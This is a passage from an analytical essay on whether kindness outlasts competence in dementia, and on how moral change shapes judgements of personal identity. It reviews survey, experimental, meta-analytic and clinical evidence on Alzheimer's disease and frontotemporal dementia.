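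Each respondent rated the severity of the patient's symptoms and then how much the patient had changed on 64 traits since the disease began, from −2 (shows the trait much less) to 2 (shows it much more). The analysis used the 15 traits that an earlier group of raters had most closely associated with morality, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and the 15 they had least associated with it. Strohminger and Nichols call the second set "personality", though it includes intelligence as well as humour and energy. Respondents then answered four questions that measured perceived identity and a fifth about how far the illness had impaired daily life.

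| Average answer | ALS | Alzheimer's | FTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still know who the patient is? (1 to 5) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Is the patient the same person underneath? (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| How deep are the changes? (0 to 100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Does the patient seem like a stranger? (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How impaired is daily functioning? (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

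The groups did not differ reliably in daily functioning, so FTD does not come last simply because those patients were more disabled. But when Strohminger and Nichols combined the four identity questions, the Alzheimer's patients scored closer to the FTD patients than to the ALS patients. The standardised mean difference (the gap between two averages, in standard deviations) was 0.45 between FTD and Alzheimer's and 1.05 between Alzheimer's and ALS. Edith's children thought she was still Edith, but many families in this survey were less sure about their own relatives.

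Strohminger and Nichols used structural equation modelling to find out which changes mattered. Part of this statistical method is estimating things that nobody can measure directly, such as how far a patient has changed morally. Each of a relative's 15 moral ratings is an imperfect sign of that change. The model treats what the ratings have in common as one hidden quantity, much as a teacher might judge a pupil's grasp of algebra from 15 exam questions. It does the same with the four questions about identity.

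The other job is to estimate how well each kind of change predicts identity change when the rest stay constant. In simplified form:

identity change = *b*₁ × moral change + *b*₂ × personality change + *b*₃ × amnesia + ... + error

The other variables need to be held constant because a patient in a late stage of illness tends to have more of every problem. In a simple correlation, an effect of moral change could therefore look like an effect of memory loss, or the reverse. Suppose two patients differ by one standard deviation in moral change but are alike on every other variable in the model. If *b*₁ is 0.73, the model predicts that their relatives' ratings of identity change will differ by 0.73 standard deviations.

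That was the actual figure for moral change across all three diseases. The figures for amnesia (−0.03) and personality (−0.005) were not distinguishable from zero. The only other reliable predictor was aphasia (trouble with language), at 0.15. Together the predictors accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in perceived identity change.

A separate model for the FTD patients measured moral change by symptoms instead of traits and gave 0.80. The symptoms were antisocial behaviour, reduced empathy, loss of inhibition and apathy. Apathy is an odd inclusion, because the story about Jim contrasted the loss of all desire with the loss of conscience. Strohminger and Nichols grouped it with the moral symptoms because relatives' ratings of it correlated with their ratings of the others. The choice probably made little difference, since the same pattern appeared when they went back to the 15 moral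 traits.

The model most relevant to the dementia argument covers only the Alzheimer's patients. Moral change was again the only statistically significant predictor, at 0.52 in the results table, though the text gives 0.56. The estimate for amnesia, which here combined five ratings of different kinds of memory, was 0.28, with a *p*-value of 0.097. If amnesia had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would still occur about one time in ten. By convention that is not significant, and the abstract says amnesia has "no measurable impact" on identity.

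The conclusion is too strong for Alzheimer's disease. The estimate for memory loss, 0.28, is more than half the estimate for morality, 0.52, and its *p*-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.05 to 0.61. That interval includes both zero and the morality estimate, so the study, with 114 patients, could not rule out that memory loss matters as much as moral change. None of the memory ratings was significant when Strohminger and Nichols entered them separately, but splitting one effect among several overlapping ratings makes each harder to detect. The near-zero figure in the combined model is not decisive either, because it rests on a single rating of amnesia against 15 ratings of moral change, and random error in a single rating usually makes its effect look smaller.

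The survey has other weaknesses. People who join support groups and finish a long questionnaire may differ from other families, perhaps because they are finding the illness harder to live with. They also had to remember, after eight years on average, what the patient used to be like. The same person supplied both measures in every correlation, in one sitting. A wife who feels that she is living with a stranger may remember her husband as kinder than he was and mark him down on all 15 moral traits, which would inflate the link between morality and identity.

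Strohminger and Nichols had good reasons for asking relatives, since many patients do not realise that they are ill, and a patient with severe memory loss cannot easily compare her present self with her past one. To check whether a worse relationship might be affecting relatives' judgements of identity, they compared a model in which identity change damages the relationship with the reverse model, and the first showed stronger links. But a survey that questions people only once cannot establish which change came first. That would require repeated ratings, ideally starting before the disease was far advanced.

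### Changes for the better

Dementia usually makes people seem worse to those around them, so the survey could not easily separate moral change from moral decline. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, separated them by rewriting the case of Gage, an American railway worker who survived an iron rod through the front of his brain in 1848. Some of his friends found him so much worse afterwards that they said he was "no longer Gage".

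Half of Tobia's 140 participants read that a kind Phineas became cruel after the accident, and half that a cruel Phineas became kind. They then read about two characters, Art and Bart, who disagree about the case. Art thinks that one person went through some changes, while Bart thinks that the original Phineas died and a different person now exists. Participants picked a number from 1 to 7, with low numbers for siding with Art and high numbers for siding with Bart. The average was 3.26 when Phineas got worse and 2.61 when he got better. Both averages are on Art's side of the scale, but participants leaned more towards Bart when Phineas got worse, even though the size of the change was the same in both stories. Tobia found a similar gap with the philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who fears that he will lose his socialist ideals.

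In *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues attribute the gap to a widespread belief that everyone has a morally good "true self". People think that a cruel man who becomes kind has revealed his real nature, but that a kind man who becomes cruel is no longer the same person. The belief does not depend on good evidence about the man himself. De Freitas and colleagues report that it takes a similar form in different cultures, and that people regard morally good traits as innate and stable over time.

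*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated two earlier experiments on this belief. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews studies before and after data collection, judged the replication successful. Both liberal and conservative participants again thought that behaviour closer to their own moral values better reflected a person's true self.

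Moral improvements also affect judgements of identity, however. In the pill experiment, the moral item with the highest score (73.6) was the removal of psychopathy, which is surely an improvement. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of a research project on the moral-self effect, also says that moral change in either direction disrupts identity more than memory loss does. The direction of the change seems to influence the size of the effect but not to account for all of it.

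The belief in a good true self is a serious problem for evidence about dementia. Tobia's result suggests that the family of Strohminger's acquaintance, who grew nicer during her illness, would have been more willing to call her the same person than if she had grown meaner by the same amount. So when a family says that a patient is still herself, they may mean that her character has not changed, or only that they like how it has changed. The belief could also affect how relatives interpret small signs. A son who assumes his mother's kindness is permanent may see it in a smile that another visitor would call a reflex, and dismiss a cruel remark as a symptom of the disease.

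Tobia also extends his argument to the dispute about advance directives. Some people feel that a patient with advanced Alzheimer's is no longer the individual who signed the document. They may think they are responding to how different the patient has become, when they are actually responding to her change for the worse. A follow-up paper by Tobia, *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, found that the direction of a change can affect ethical judgements as well.

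### The same person or a similar one

A man may come home from a war so changed that his wife says he is not the same person. She means that he is very different, not that someone else, such as an identical twin, has taken his place. He is still the same individual, which philosophers call numerical identity, but he is less similar to the man who left. Starmans and Bloom (2018) argue in *Nothing Personal* that many experiments on personal identity were meant to study numerical identity but measured only similarity.

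De Freitas and colleagues replied that similarity cannot explain the results, because a change from bad to good is as large as the reverse, yet people judge the two differently. They also report that participants' beliefs about a good essence accounted for their judgements of identity, while their similarity ratings did not. They think families mean it when they say that a patient with dementia is no longer there.

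Starmans and Bloom reply in *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?* that kindness may well be the most important thing about a man named Bob, but that he would not cease to exist if he lost it. They accept that people have a notion of a good true self. They also accept the asymmetry between moral improvement and decline, and say that improvement simply seems less of a transformation. They compare the remark that Phineas Gage was "no longer Gage" to saying "I'm just not myself today".

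Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues tested the point in *One—But Not the Same*. They gave a new group Tobia's story and his question about Art and Bart, and found almost the same gap, 3.32 against 2.65. Then they asked how many people the story described, not counting Art, Bart and the doctors. They excluded the few who answered three or more. Of the rest, 93 per cent of those who read about an improvement answered one, as did 92 per cent of those who read about a decline. Participants also agreed that the man after the accident had once had the opposite character, which would make no sense if he had only just come into existence.

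A second experiment used the story about Jim. Participants were again least inclined to call him "still Jim" when he had no conscience. But the difference between losing conscience and losing memory was half the size Strohminger and Nichols had found (0.29 standard deviations against 0.58) and was not statistically significant. More than 90 per cent of participants counted one person, whether Jim had lost his conscience or his memory. This is strong evidence that Starmans and Bloom are right about what most participants mean.

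Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, tried to defend the stronger reading. People owe special duties to loved ones, such as their mothers, so participants who thought that a loved one had literally been replaced should feel those duties weaken. Each participant imagined that a mad scientist had swapped the brain of somebody close to them with a stranger's. Both patients then fell ill, and there was medicine for only one. When the patients had also lost their consciences, 23 per cent of participants said they would save neither, compared with 5 per cent when the patients had lost their memories and 7 per cent when their minds had not changed.

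This does not settle much, because someone might refuse to save a man without a conscience for fear of what he would do next, while still believing he is her brother. The result also did not hold up in a second, preregistered study, in which participants had to decide which patient to take home and care for. Loss of conscience did not disrupt identity more than loss of memory, or even more than no psychological change at all, and Everett and colleagues could not explain why.

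The overall record is better than that study suggests. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, report a successful replication of the 2014 paper, with added comparisons between morality, ideology and religion. FORRT's entry on *The essential moral self*, in an online atlas of replications, lists only this attempt. The ranking of morality above memory therefore seems fairly reliable for imagined cases, although the size of the difference varies with the story. None of these studies repeated the survey of patients' families.

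The strength of the effect may also depend on who is judging. According to the summary in *Investigating the Moral Self*, people with more psychopathic traits, within the normal range, give less extra weight to morality when they judge identity, and some give it no extra weight. The summary gives no figures, so the finding is tentative. If it holds, two brothers could agree about every change in their mother and still disagree about whether she is the same person, because one cares less about kindness.

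### Centrality and persistence

The dementia argument depends little on whether participants had numerical identity or similarity in mind. Either way, the studies measure how central a trait is, meaning how much a change in it alters an observer's view of who somebody is. Premise 1 is about persistence, meaning how long a trait lasts as a disease advances. A more central trait may not last longer, just as a pianist may get arthritis in her hands before her knees even though her hands matter more to her career.

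A simple formula makes the difference clearer. Suppose that an observer's sense of how much a patient's identity has changed is

*I* = *w*₁*M* + *w*₂*C*

where *M* is the patient's loss of good will, *C* is her loss of competence, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights that the observer gives them. Take weights of 0.7 and 0.1, purely for illustration. A patient who has lost 1 point of good will and 9 of competence scores 1.6. Another who has lost 8 points of good will and 2 of competence scores 5.8. The weights are the same in both cases, but good will has outlasted competence only in the first patient. The studies of the moral-self effect estimate the weights. Premise 1 says that in some patients *M* is smaller than *C*, and no set of weights can show that.

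The figure of 0.73 from the 2015 survey measures whether patients who had changed more than others morally also seemed less like themselves, not how much moral change there was. Strohminger and Nichols standardised every variable before fitting their models, which includes subtracting its average. If every patient had lost one more point on every moral trait, and the scale had had room for it, the figure would have been the same.

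Evidence that a patient is still kind would have to come from her conduct or from tests, rather than from a relative's judgement that she seems the same. If moral change is what makes patients seem different, a relative who says that a patient is the same person underneath probably also thinks that she is still kind. But both judgements are the relative's opinion, and the belief in a good true self may have shaped them.

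The Alzheimer's results also count against a simple version of the dementia argument, which holds that the disease damages the intellect but leaves character alone. Moral change predicted identity change among these 114 patients, so their relatives must have reported more moral change in some patients than in others. The patients with more reported moral change seemed less like the people their families remembered.

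## What lasts and what changes in Alzheimer's disease

Doctors use personality change as one criterion for diagnosing dementia, so they expect relatives of a patient with Alzheimer's disease to notice some change. Premise 1, that some people's good will outlasts their competence, depends on which traits change and by how much.

Psychologists have asked relatives to describe patients as they were before the disease and as they are now. They have also asked thousands of older people, some of whom later became ill, to describe themselves every few years. Other researchers have given patients moral dilemmas or shown them sad films. The results are hard to combine, partly because relatives and patients disagree about some traits and because a person can be moved by other people's feelings without wanting to help.

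### Five traits

Most studies of personality in dementia use the five-factor model, which describes people by five broad traits. Neuroticism is the tendency to feel negative emotions such as fear and sadness. Extraversion is the tendency to be outgoing and energetic, and openness is a liking for new experiences and ideas. Agreeableness is the tendency to be kind, cooperative and trusting, and conscientiousness is the tendency to be organised, persistent and careful. Questionnaires often divide each trait into narrower facets, and *The relationship between personality traits and Alzheimer's disease* (Bednorz and Religa, 2026) lists them in full.

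Agreeableness is the closest of the Big Five traits to good will because its facets include altruism and tender-mindedness, but they also include modesty and compliance. A man who begins to refuse baths becomes less compliant, so his agreeableness score may drop even though he wishes nobody harm. Other facets related to good will belong to different traits: warmth to extraversion, dutifulness to conscientiousness, and angry hostility to neuroticism.

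The facets of conscientiousness include competence and self-discipline, so a patient's score falls partly because her skills decline, even though the trait sounds like a moral one. Some questionnaires make this worse by including items that depend on memory. *The associations between personality traits and quality of life*, a paper on people with dementia and their carers, notes that one short questionnaire includes the statement "I often forget to put things back in their proper place". A scrupulously honest woman could lose points on that item because of memory loss.

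### What relatives report

In a typical informant study, a husband fills in a questionnaire about his wife twice, once for how she was before the illness and once for how she is now. Researchers then express the change in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ from one another.

*Personality Changes With Dementia From the Informant Perspective* (Islam, Mazumder and Schwabe-Warf, 2019) combined a new sample of 50 patients with earlier studies, for a total of 18 samples and 542 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, a smaller decline that leaves daily life mostly intact. The largest changes, all above one standard deviation, were falls in conscientiousness and extraversion and a rise in neuroticism. Within conscientiousness, self-discipline and competence fell most. Patients also had less energy, asserted themselves less and coped less well with stress.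 Agreeableness was not among the largest changes. An older systematic review, *Personality changes in Alzheimer's disease* (2011), reports that agreeableness fell consistently, but that conscientiousness changed most, falling by two to three standard deviations.

A more recent set of preregistered meta-analyses, with searches up to November 2024, combined 26 informant studies covering 1,069 people. Neuroticism again rose by more than one standard deviation in dementia, while extraversion and conscientiousness fell by more than one. Changes were smaller in mild cognitive impairment. To the researchers' surprise, people with frontotemporal dementia had changed slightly less than people with Alzheimer's disease.

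That result is odd, because frontotemporal dementia can destroy concern for others. One likely reason is that a five-factor questionnaire measures energy, order and calm as well as kindness, and Alzheimer's patients lose a great deal of the first three. Frontotemporal dementia also includes forms that mainly affect language and leave social behaviour relatively intact at first. Any patients with these forms in the studies would have lowered the average personality change for frontotemporal dementia. Total personality change is therefore a poor measure of how much good will a patient has lost.

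A small Brazilian study, *Changes in personality traits in patients with Alzheimer's Disease* (Lopes, Bahia and colleagues, 2022), looked at kindness separately. The study included 30 newly diagnosed patients, 16 with mild dementia and 14 with moderate. A spouse or child who had lived with the patient for at least 15 years rated 126 statements on a seven-point scale, first for the patient ten years earlier and then for the patient now.

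| Facet | Ten years ago | Now | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 5.63 | 2.72 | −2.15 |
| Commitment | 5.07 | 3.16 | −1.37 |
| Kindness | 5.77 | 4.20 | −1.06 |
| Pro-sociability | 5.85 | 5.25 | −0.56 |
| Trust in people | 4.90 | 4.52 | −0.27 (not significant) |

Kindness fell about half as far as competence, which is the order premise 1 predicts. But kindness still fell by one standard deviation, which is large. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, relatives now see the average patient as less kind than about 85 per cent of the same group had been ten years earlier. The study had no healthy comparison group, and it relied on relatives' memories of a decade ago. A standard deviation of kindness also may not be the same amount of loss as a standard deviation of competence.

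Lopes and colleagues also found that "socialization", their name for agreeableness, had changed by a similar amount in mild and moderate dementia. If kindness wore away steadily, the moderate group should have lost more of it. However, one group had only 16 patients and the other 14, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

Some differences between people also last, though an average fall can hide this. In *Meta-Analysis of Personality Traits in Alzheimer's Disease*, D'Iorio, Garramone and colleagues (2018) describe several patterns that researchers have proposed. The disease might exaggerate a patient's old personality into a caricature, or give all patients much the same "Alzheimer personality". It might also shift everyone in the same direction while preserving the differences between them, or change people at random.

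Terracciano, Islam and colleagues (2018), in a conference abstract on the same data as the 2019 meta-analysis, report moderate to high correlations between past and present ratings. This fits a pattern in which people's scores shift by similar amounts, so the differences between them remain. Suppose two sisters develop the disease, and one falls from 80 to 65 for kindness while the other falls from 60 to 45. The first is still the kinder of the two, and kinder than her sister was before the disease. Her family could reasonably call her kind even though a researcher could reasonably report that her kindness had declined. The correlations need some caution, though, because the same relative supplied both ratings, and a son who has always admired his mother may rate her highly at both times.

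### What patients report

If researchers collect self-reports before the disease begins, nobody has to remember what the person was like ten years ago. Terracciano, An and colleagues (2017), in *Personality Change in the Preclinical Phase of Alzheimer Disease*, followed 2,046 older adults in Baltimore for up to 36 years. None had cognitive impairment at the start, and 194 later developed Alzheimer's disease.

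Before the onset of the disease, agreeableness changed at almost the same rate in these 194 people as in those who stayed well. The margin of error allows for a difference of only about a tenth of a standard deviation per decade. But the last questionnaires came an average of three and a half years before dementia, so the study could have missed a drop just before diagnosis.

The Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey, also showed personality changes during the illness. Participants described their own personalities every four years from 2006 to 2020. *How do people change before and during dementia?*, from Florida State University College of Medicine, summarises the results for 22,611 people, 5,507 of whom had cognitive impairment. The researchers estimated how fast each trait changed, after allowing for normal ageing.

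The slope for agreeableness was −0.11 before impairment and −0.35 during it. For conscientiousness, it was −0.12 before and −0.34 during. Extraversion and openness declined less than half as fast as these two traits during impairment. The summary does not give a unit for the slopes, so −0.35 cannot be read as a fall of 0.35 standard deviations, but the slopes can be compared with each other. Agreeableness fell about three times as fast during impairment as before it, and at about the same rate as conscientiousness.

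The meta-analyses with searches to November 2024 included 13 self-report studies covering 6,895 people. Changes were between 0 and 0.2 standard deviations before dementia, and between 0.3 and 0.5 once people had it. These are much smaller than the changes relatives describe. Part of the gap may arise because people have to understand a questionnaire to fill it in, so self-reports probably leave out many of the patients who have changed most.

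### Why relatives and patients disagree

D'Iorio and colleagues separated ratings by relatives from ratings by patients. Their meta-analysis covered ten studies, with 603 Alzheimer's patients and 679 healthy people. Differences are in standard deviations, and a negative figure means patients scored lower than healthy people.

| Trait | Relatives' ratings (95% confidence interval) | Patients' own ratings (95% confidence interval) |
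|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.92 (0.61 to 1.23) | 0.45 (0.20 to 0.70) |
| Extraversion | −0.78 (−1.36 to −0.19) | −0.76 (−1.49 to −0.02) |
| Openness | −1.11 (−1.46 to −0.77) | −1.15 (−1.58 to −0.72) |
| Agreeableness | −0.42 (−0.61 to −0.24) | −0.44 (−0.94 to 0.05) |
| Conscientiousness | −1.12 (−2.00 to −0.24) | −0.39 (−0.87 to 0.09) |

D'Iorio and colleagues' estimates of how much less agreeable patients are than healthy people are almost identical whether relatives or patients do the rating (−0.42 and −0.44). These figures don't support their conclusion that only relatives rate patients as less agreeable. The estimate from patients' ratings missed statistical significance because it came from only four comparisons, whose results varied widely. The two kinds of rating differ mainly in conscientiousness and, to a lesser extent, neuroticism.

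Memory loss could explain the gap in conscientiousness. A woman who does not remember leaving the gas on has little reason to stop describing herself as careful. The Baltimore study offers some indirect support. People who later developed Alzheimer's disease rated themselves about a third of a standard deviation lower on conscientiousness while they were still well. Patients in the meta-analysis rated themselves 0.39 lower, roughly as expected if they were describing their former selves. Memory loss does not explain the gap in agreeableness, because the Baltimore group hardly differed from other people on that trait before the disease.

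Relatives can also be biased. An exhausted daughter may find it hard to rate her father as cooperative. Tolea and Galvin (2020), in *Relationship Between Patient and Informant Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Status*, compared ratings from 79 pairs of patients and carers, most of them dealing with dementia or mild cognitive impairment. They note that relatives asked about lifelong traits often describe the patient before the disease, while patients may describe themselves as they are now. That could cause disagreement, but it does not easily explain why relatives gave lower ratings for agreeableness than patients did, because one would expect higher ratings if relatives were describing the healthier person. Agreement on that trait was only moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

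Support for premise 1 depends on whose reports one trusts. Relatives report that conscientiousness falls much further than agreeableness, as one would expect if skill is lost before kindness, but patients report that the two fall by about the same amount. A critic could say that kindness only seems to last better because relatives perceive it that way.

Researchers can test whether a patient has lost competence without relying on a questionnaire. In Lopes and colleagues' study, patients with mild dementia averaged 22.1 out of 30 on a short test of mental abilities, and those with moderate dementia averaged 14.5. Patients who report little loss of competence are therefore probably wrong. Kindness is harder to test, but some researchers have tried to measure it more directly with moral tasks.

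### Moral dilemmas

*Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies. Seven of them included a total of 127 patients with Alzheimer's disease.

Several of the studies used versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the impersonal version, the participant can pull a switch to send it down another track, where it will kill one person instead. In the personal version, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Healthy people tend to find the personal version much more disturbing. Fong and colleagues (2017) gave 11 Alzheimer's patients both kinds of dilemma and measured their bodily arousal. Like the healthy participants, the patients showed more arousal and more conflict over the personal dilemmas.

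Mendez, Anderson and Shapira (2005) found that 26 Alzheimer's patients still knew common moral norms and could still make impersonal moral judgements. In Torralva and colleagues (2000), however, 25 patients did clearly worse than healthy people in an interview about moral judgement. Low scores went with poor abstract and visuospatial reasoning, but had no significant link to psychiatric or behavioural symptoms. The study therefore found no evidence that patients who reasoned worse about morality also behaved worse.

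Capitani and colleagues conclude that people with Alzheimer's disease typically lose some of their ability to reason about moral questions but keep an emotional aversion to harming others. For example, the man who fetched the wrong tablets loses some of his judgement but still hates to see his wife in pain. Capitani and colleagues explain that the disease at first does relatively little damage to the limbic system and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which help to produce emotional responses to harm. This supports premise 1, but it also supports the rival to premise 2, which is that kindness lasts because of which parts of the brain the disease damages.

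Reluctance to push a man off an imaginary bridge is also only a small part of good will. Refusing requires no sacrifice from the participant, and someone who is merely squeamish would refuse too. Capitani and colleagues left out studies of cheating, which might have shown whether patients stay honest when they could gain by cheating. They also warn that many samples were small and that researchers often failed to account for the severity of the disease. The evidence is therefore reasonably good that mild Alzheimer's disease does not make people indifferent to harm, but it is weak on how long their concern about harm lasts.

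### Feelings that outlast memories

Caring about somebody takes more than a brief feeling, so it matters whether emotions last in patients who forget a visit within minutes. In *Feelings Without Memory in Alzheimer Disease*, Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel (2014) showed clips from sad and happy films to 17 patients and 17 healthy people. The patients stayed sad or happy even though they could not remember the films. Guzmán-Vélez concluded that "the emotional life of an Alzheimer's patient is alive and well" (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2014).

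The sample limits that conclusion to the early part of the disease. According to *Robust følelsesmæssig erindring ved Alzheimers sygdom*, a summary by the Danish dementia centre Videnscenter for Demens, ten of the patients had very mild dementia and seven had mild dementia. The experiment was also about the patients' own moods, not their concern for other people. Lasting emotion makes both lasting care and lasting resentment possible. A grandmother may stay cheerful all afternoon after a visit she has forgotten and be nicer to the next person who comes in. But if a nurse handles her roughly, she may be curt with the next person without knowing why.

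Emotional contagion looks more like kindness. The review *Self-awareness in Dementia* defines it as the automatic echoing of other people's emotional states. In *Heightened emotional contagion in mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease*, Sturm, Yokoyama and colleagues (2013) measured it in 111 healthy people, 62 with mild cognitive impairment and 64 with Alzheimer's disease. National Geographic reports that contagion increased as the disease progressed and patients who had lost more tissue from the temporal lobe had higher scores.

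Emotional contagion rises as brain tissue is lost, so it is unlikely to be something the disease has simply spared. Sturm and colleagues suggest that damage to parts of the temporal lobe weakens the ability to detect emotional signals and inhibit emotion, which makes the brain's emotion-generating mechanisms more active. Gopnik thought Edith's warmth became more noticeable with age. Some of that warmth may have been the kindness she always had, and some may have been a symptom of these changes.

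An emotional contagion score doesn't distinguish between catching someone's distress and caring about them. A woman in a care home may start crying when her neighbour sobs. If she then takes the neighbour's hand, contagion has probably helped to produce a kind act. If she hurries out of the room because the noise upsets her, she has caught the feeling but shown no concern for the neighbour.

Her understanding of her neighbour may be getting worse at the same time. *Deficits in emotion processing in Alzheimer's disease*, a systematic review, reports that patients are worse at identifying other people's emotions and telling them apart, though the problem can be subtle in the mild stages. *Differences and Similarities in Empathy Deficit and Its Neural Basis*, which compares two forms of Alzheimer's disease, reports that the ability to take another person's perspective declines over time while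 emotional contagion grows. A patient might become more upset by other people's distress and less able to work out what would relieve it.

### Agitation, aggression and suspicion

Catching other people's feelings can also make a patient harder to live with. *Preserved Consciousness in Alzheimer's Disease and Other Dementias* quotes researchers who describe patients' social sensitivity as "strikingly preserved" but add that negative emotions caught from others can appear as behavioural symptoms. If a carer is tense, the patient may become tense too, and then shout or resist being dressed.

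Such symptoms have been part of the disease since its first description. Lopes and colleagues recall that the husband of Auguste D., Alois Alzheimer's original patient, had noticed her paranoia, crying and aggression. *Why looking at the whole hippocampus is not enough* reports emotional symptoms of some kind in 75 per cent of people with Alzheimer's disease and 35 to 75 per cent of people with mild cognitive impairment. The most frequent are depression and anxiety, neither of which implies ill will, so the 75 per cent is not a rate of aggression or suspicion. In the contagion study, depressive symptoms became more severe as the disease progressed.

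Aggression and suspicion challenge the picture of the kind patient more directly, but they can come from lost competence. A woman hides her purse, forgets that she has done so, and accuses her carer of theft. A man hits the nurse who is trying to undress him because he thinks she is a stranger. Each acts on a false belief, and a healthy, kind person who held the same belief might do much the same. It would be different if the man recognized the nurse and hit her because his dinner was late. Counting accusations and blows without separating these cases would overstate the loss of good will.

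*Psychopathology Changes in Alzheimer's Disease* compares Alzheimer's patients with a control group on a screening questionnaire for personality disorders. The patients scored higher on the group of disorders that includes paranoid personality and on the group that includes avoidant and dependent personality, but not significantly higher on the group that includes antisocial and narcissistic personality. This is what one would expect if patients became more fearful and mistrustful without becoming callous. But a screening questionnaire is a rough measure, and the lack of a significant increase does not prove there was none.

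False beliefs do not explain every decline that relatives report. A patient may stop asking about her sister's health, or stop noticing that her husband is tired, without believing anything false about either of them. Forgetfulness and apathy may explain some of this and a real loss of concern the rest, but a kindness rating does not distinguish these causes.

### How far premise 1 holds

A fall in average kindness does not refute premise 1, which is only about some patients. The figures from Lopes and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many patients fit the description. Kindness fell by 1.57 points on average, and the test statistic for that fall was 5.37. For a comparison of the same people at two times, the spread of individual changes follows from

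standard deviation of change = average change × √*n* ÷ *t*

With 30 patients, the standard deviation of the changes is 1.57 × √30 ÷ 5.37, or about 1.6 points. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, about 16 per cent of patients (five of the 30) had become no less kind in their relatives' eyes. The same calculation for competence gives about 4 per cent, or one patient, with no decline. So perhaps four or five patients had lost competence and kept their kindness. Random error in the ratings would inflate that number by spreading the changes out, and belief in a good true self may have led some relatives to rate generously. Still, the result makes it plausible that patients like Edith exist, though they seem to be a minority.

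Many more patients, perhaps most, fit a weaker version of the premise, in which they lose some kindness but more competence. Relatives' ratings support this, and so do the moral tasks, in which patients with poor moral reasoning still recoiled from causing harm. Patients' ratings of themselves do not support it, but those ratings are least reliable about competence.

This evidence comes mainly from people with mild or moderate dementia. Lopes and colleagues excluded patients with severe dementia, and the film experiment included nobody beyond the mild stage. *Preserved Consciousness in Alzheimer's Disease and Other Dementias* describes emotion as preserved into the late stages, when it remains an important means of communication, but emotion is only one part of good will. Somebody would have to watch what a woman who no longer speaks does when her son is upset to find out whether she still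 cares about him.

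## Loss of moral concern in frontotemporal dementia

Relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease usually report that competence has declined more than kindness. People with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia often lose kindness first. A patient may still follow a conversation and know the rules of decent behaviour, but no longer care whether anyone gets hurt. Such patients are a problem for premise 2, because moral concern should not be among the first things lost if it needs little capacity or is robustly stored.

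### How the disease unfolds

*Assessing criminal responsibility and recidivism risk* (Karcher, Hamza and Jantzi, 2024) describes a man who had worked for the same Swiss company for more than twenty years. He was married with three children, was president of a sports club and had no criminal record. In 2019, when he was in his mid-forties, he became irritable and began sending his children insulting messages. He was often rude without noticing and kept to himself for long periods, even on family holidays. His wife filed for divorce. His employer, who had already disciplined him for lack of motivation, dismissed him.

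A month later he e-mailed a former business associate, demanding several thousand francs and threatening to accuse the associate of illegal activity to the police. He also sent sexual advances to a woman in the sports club. A psychiatrist first suspected a psychotic illness with manic features, and a brain scan looked reassuring. Doctors saw mild shrinkage of the right frontal lobe only when they reread the scan with frontotemporal dementia in mind. They diagnosed bvFTD ten months after the offences.

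The man told forensic experts that he had known his actions were illegal but had put quick profit ahead of the legal consequences. He also wrote one victim a letter of apology. So he still had moral knowledge, and enough competence to plan a blackmail. The experts thought emotional blunting had made him indifferent to the risks. But his competence was not intact, since they also found poor judgement and memory problems, and he had delusions of persecution.

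Two years after the offences he was living in assisted care, could not hold a proper conversation and needed help with most everyday tasks. He was still emotionally blunted, but his behaviour no longer caused trouble. The experts rated his risk of reoffending as low, partly because he could no longer use a computer. He had become less able to do harm, which someone judging him by conduct alone might have mistaken for a recovery of character.

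### The regions that fail

Much of the early damage in bvFTD is in parts of the brain that give events emotional weight. These include the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and the neighboring orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eye sockets. They also include the anterior insula, a fold of cortex hidden between the frontal and temporal lobes, and the amygdala, a small cluster of cells deep in the temporal lobe.

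*The neurobiology of moral sense* (Marazziti, Baroni and colleagues, 2013) reviews what several of these regions seem to do. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex attaches emotional and moral value to social events and predicts their outcomes. The orbitofrontal region produces aversion in social situations, adjusts behaviour after feedback and restrains impulses from the amygdala. The amygdala responds to threats and helps people recognise facial expressions. Suppose a man thinks of a joke about a colleague's weight. Ordinarily he imagines her looking hurt, feels uncomfortable and keeps quiet. If these regions are failing, he may know just as well that the joke is rude but not feel that discomfort.

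Much of that account comes from scans of healthy people, which show that a region is active during moral judgement but not that the judgement depends on it. Studies of patients help to show whether it does. Van den Stock, Stam and colleagues (2017), in *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, gave 13 bvFTD patients and 19 healthy people 50 short scenarios. In one, a driver finds an injured hiker who will probably lose his leg without a lift to hospital, but whose blood would ruin the car's leather seats. Participants had to say whether they would leave him there to save the seats.

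The patients were more willing than healthy people to choose the harmful option in scenarios of this kind. Among the patients, these choices correlated with performance on tests of emotion in faces, tissue volume in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and resting activity in the anterior insula. Van den Stock and colleagues call the choices "utilitarian", after the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences overall. The label doesn't suit the choice in the hiker scenario, because driving on benefits only the car's owner. A high score on this question looks much more like a sign of lacking concern than of following a moral theory.

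Capitani and colleagues describe a study of 37 bvFTD patients that bears on whether lack of concern is a side effect of failing intellect. Most of the patients' deficits in empathy seemed to depend on executive function (planning, attention and self-control) or on the ability to read other people's emotions and thoughts. The exception was the loss of empathic concern, meaning sympathy for people in trouble, which neither factor explained.

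### Moral knowledge without distress

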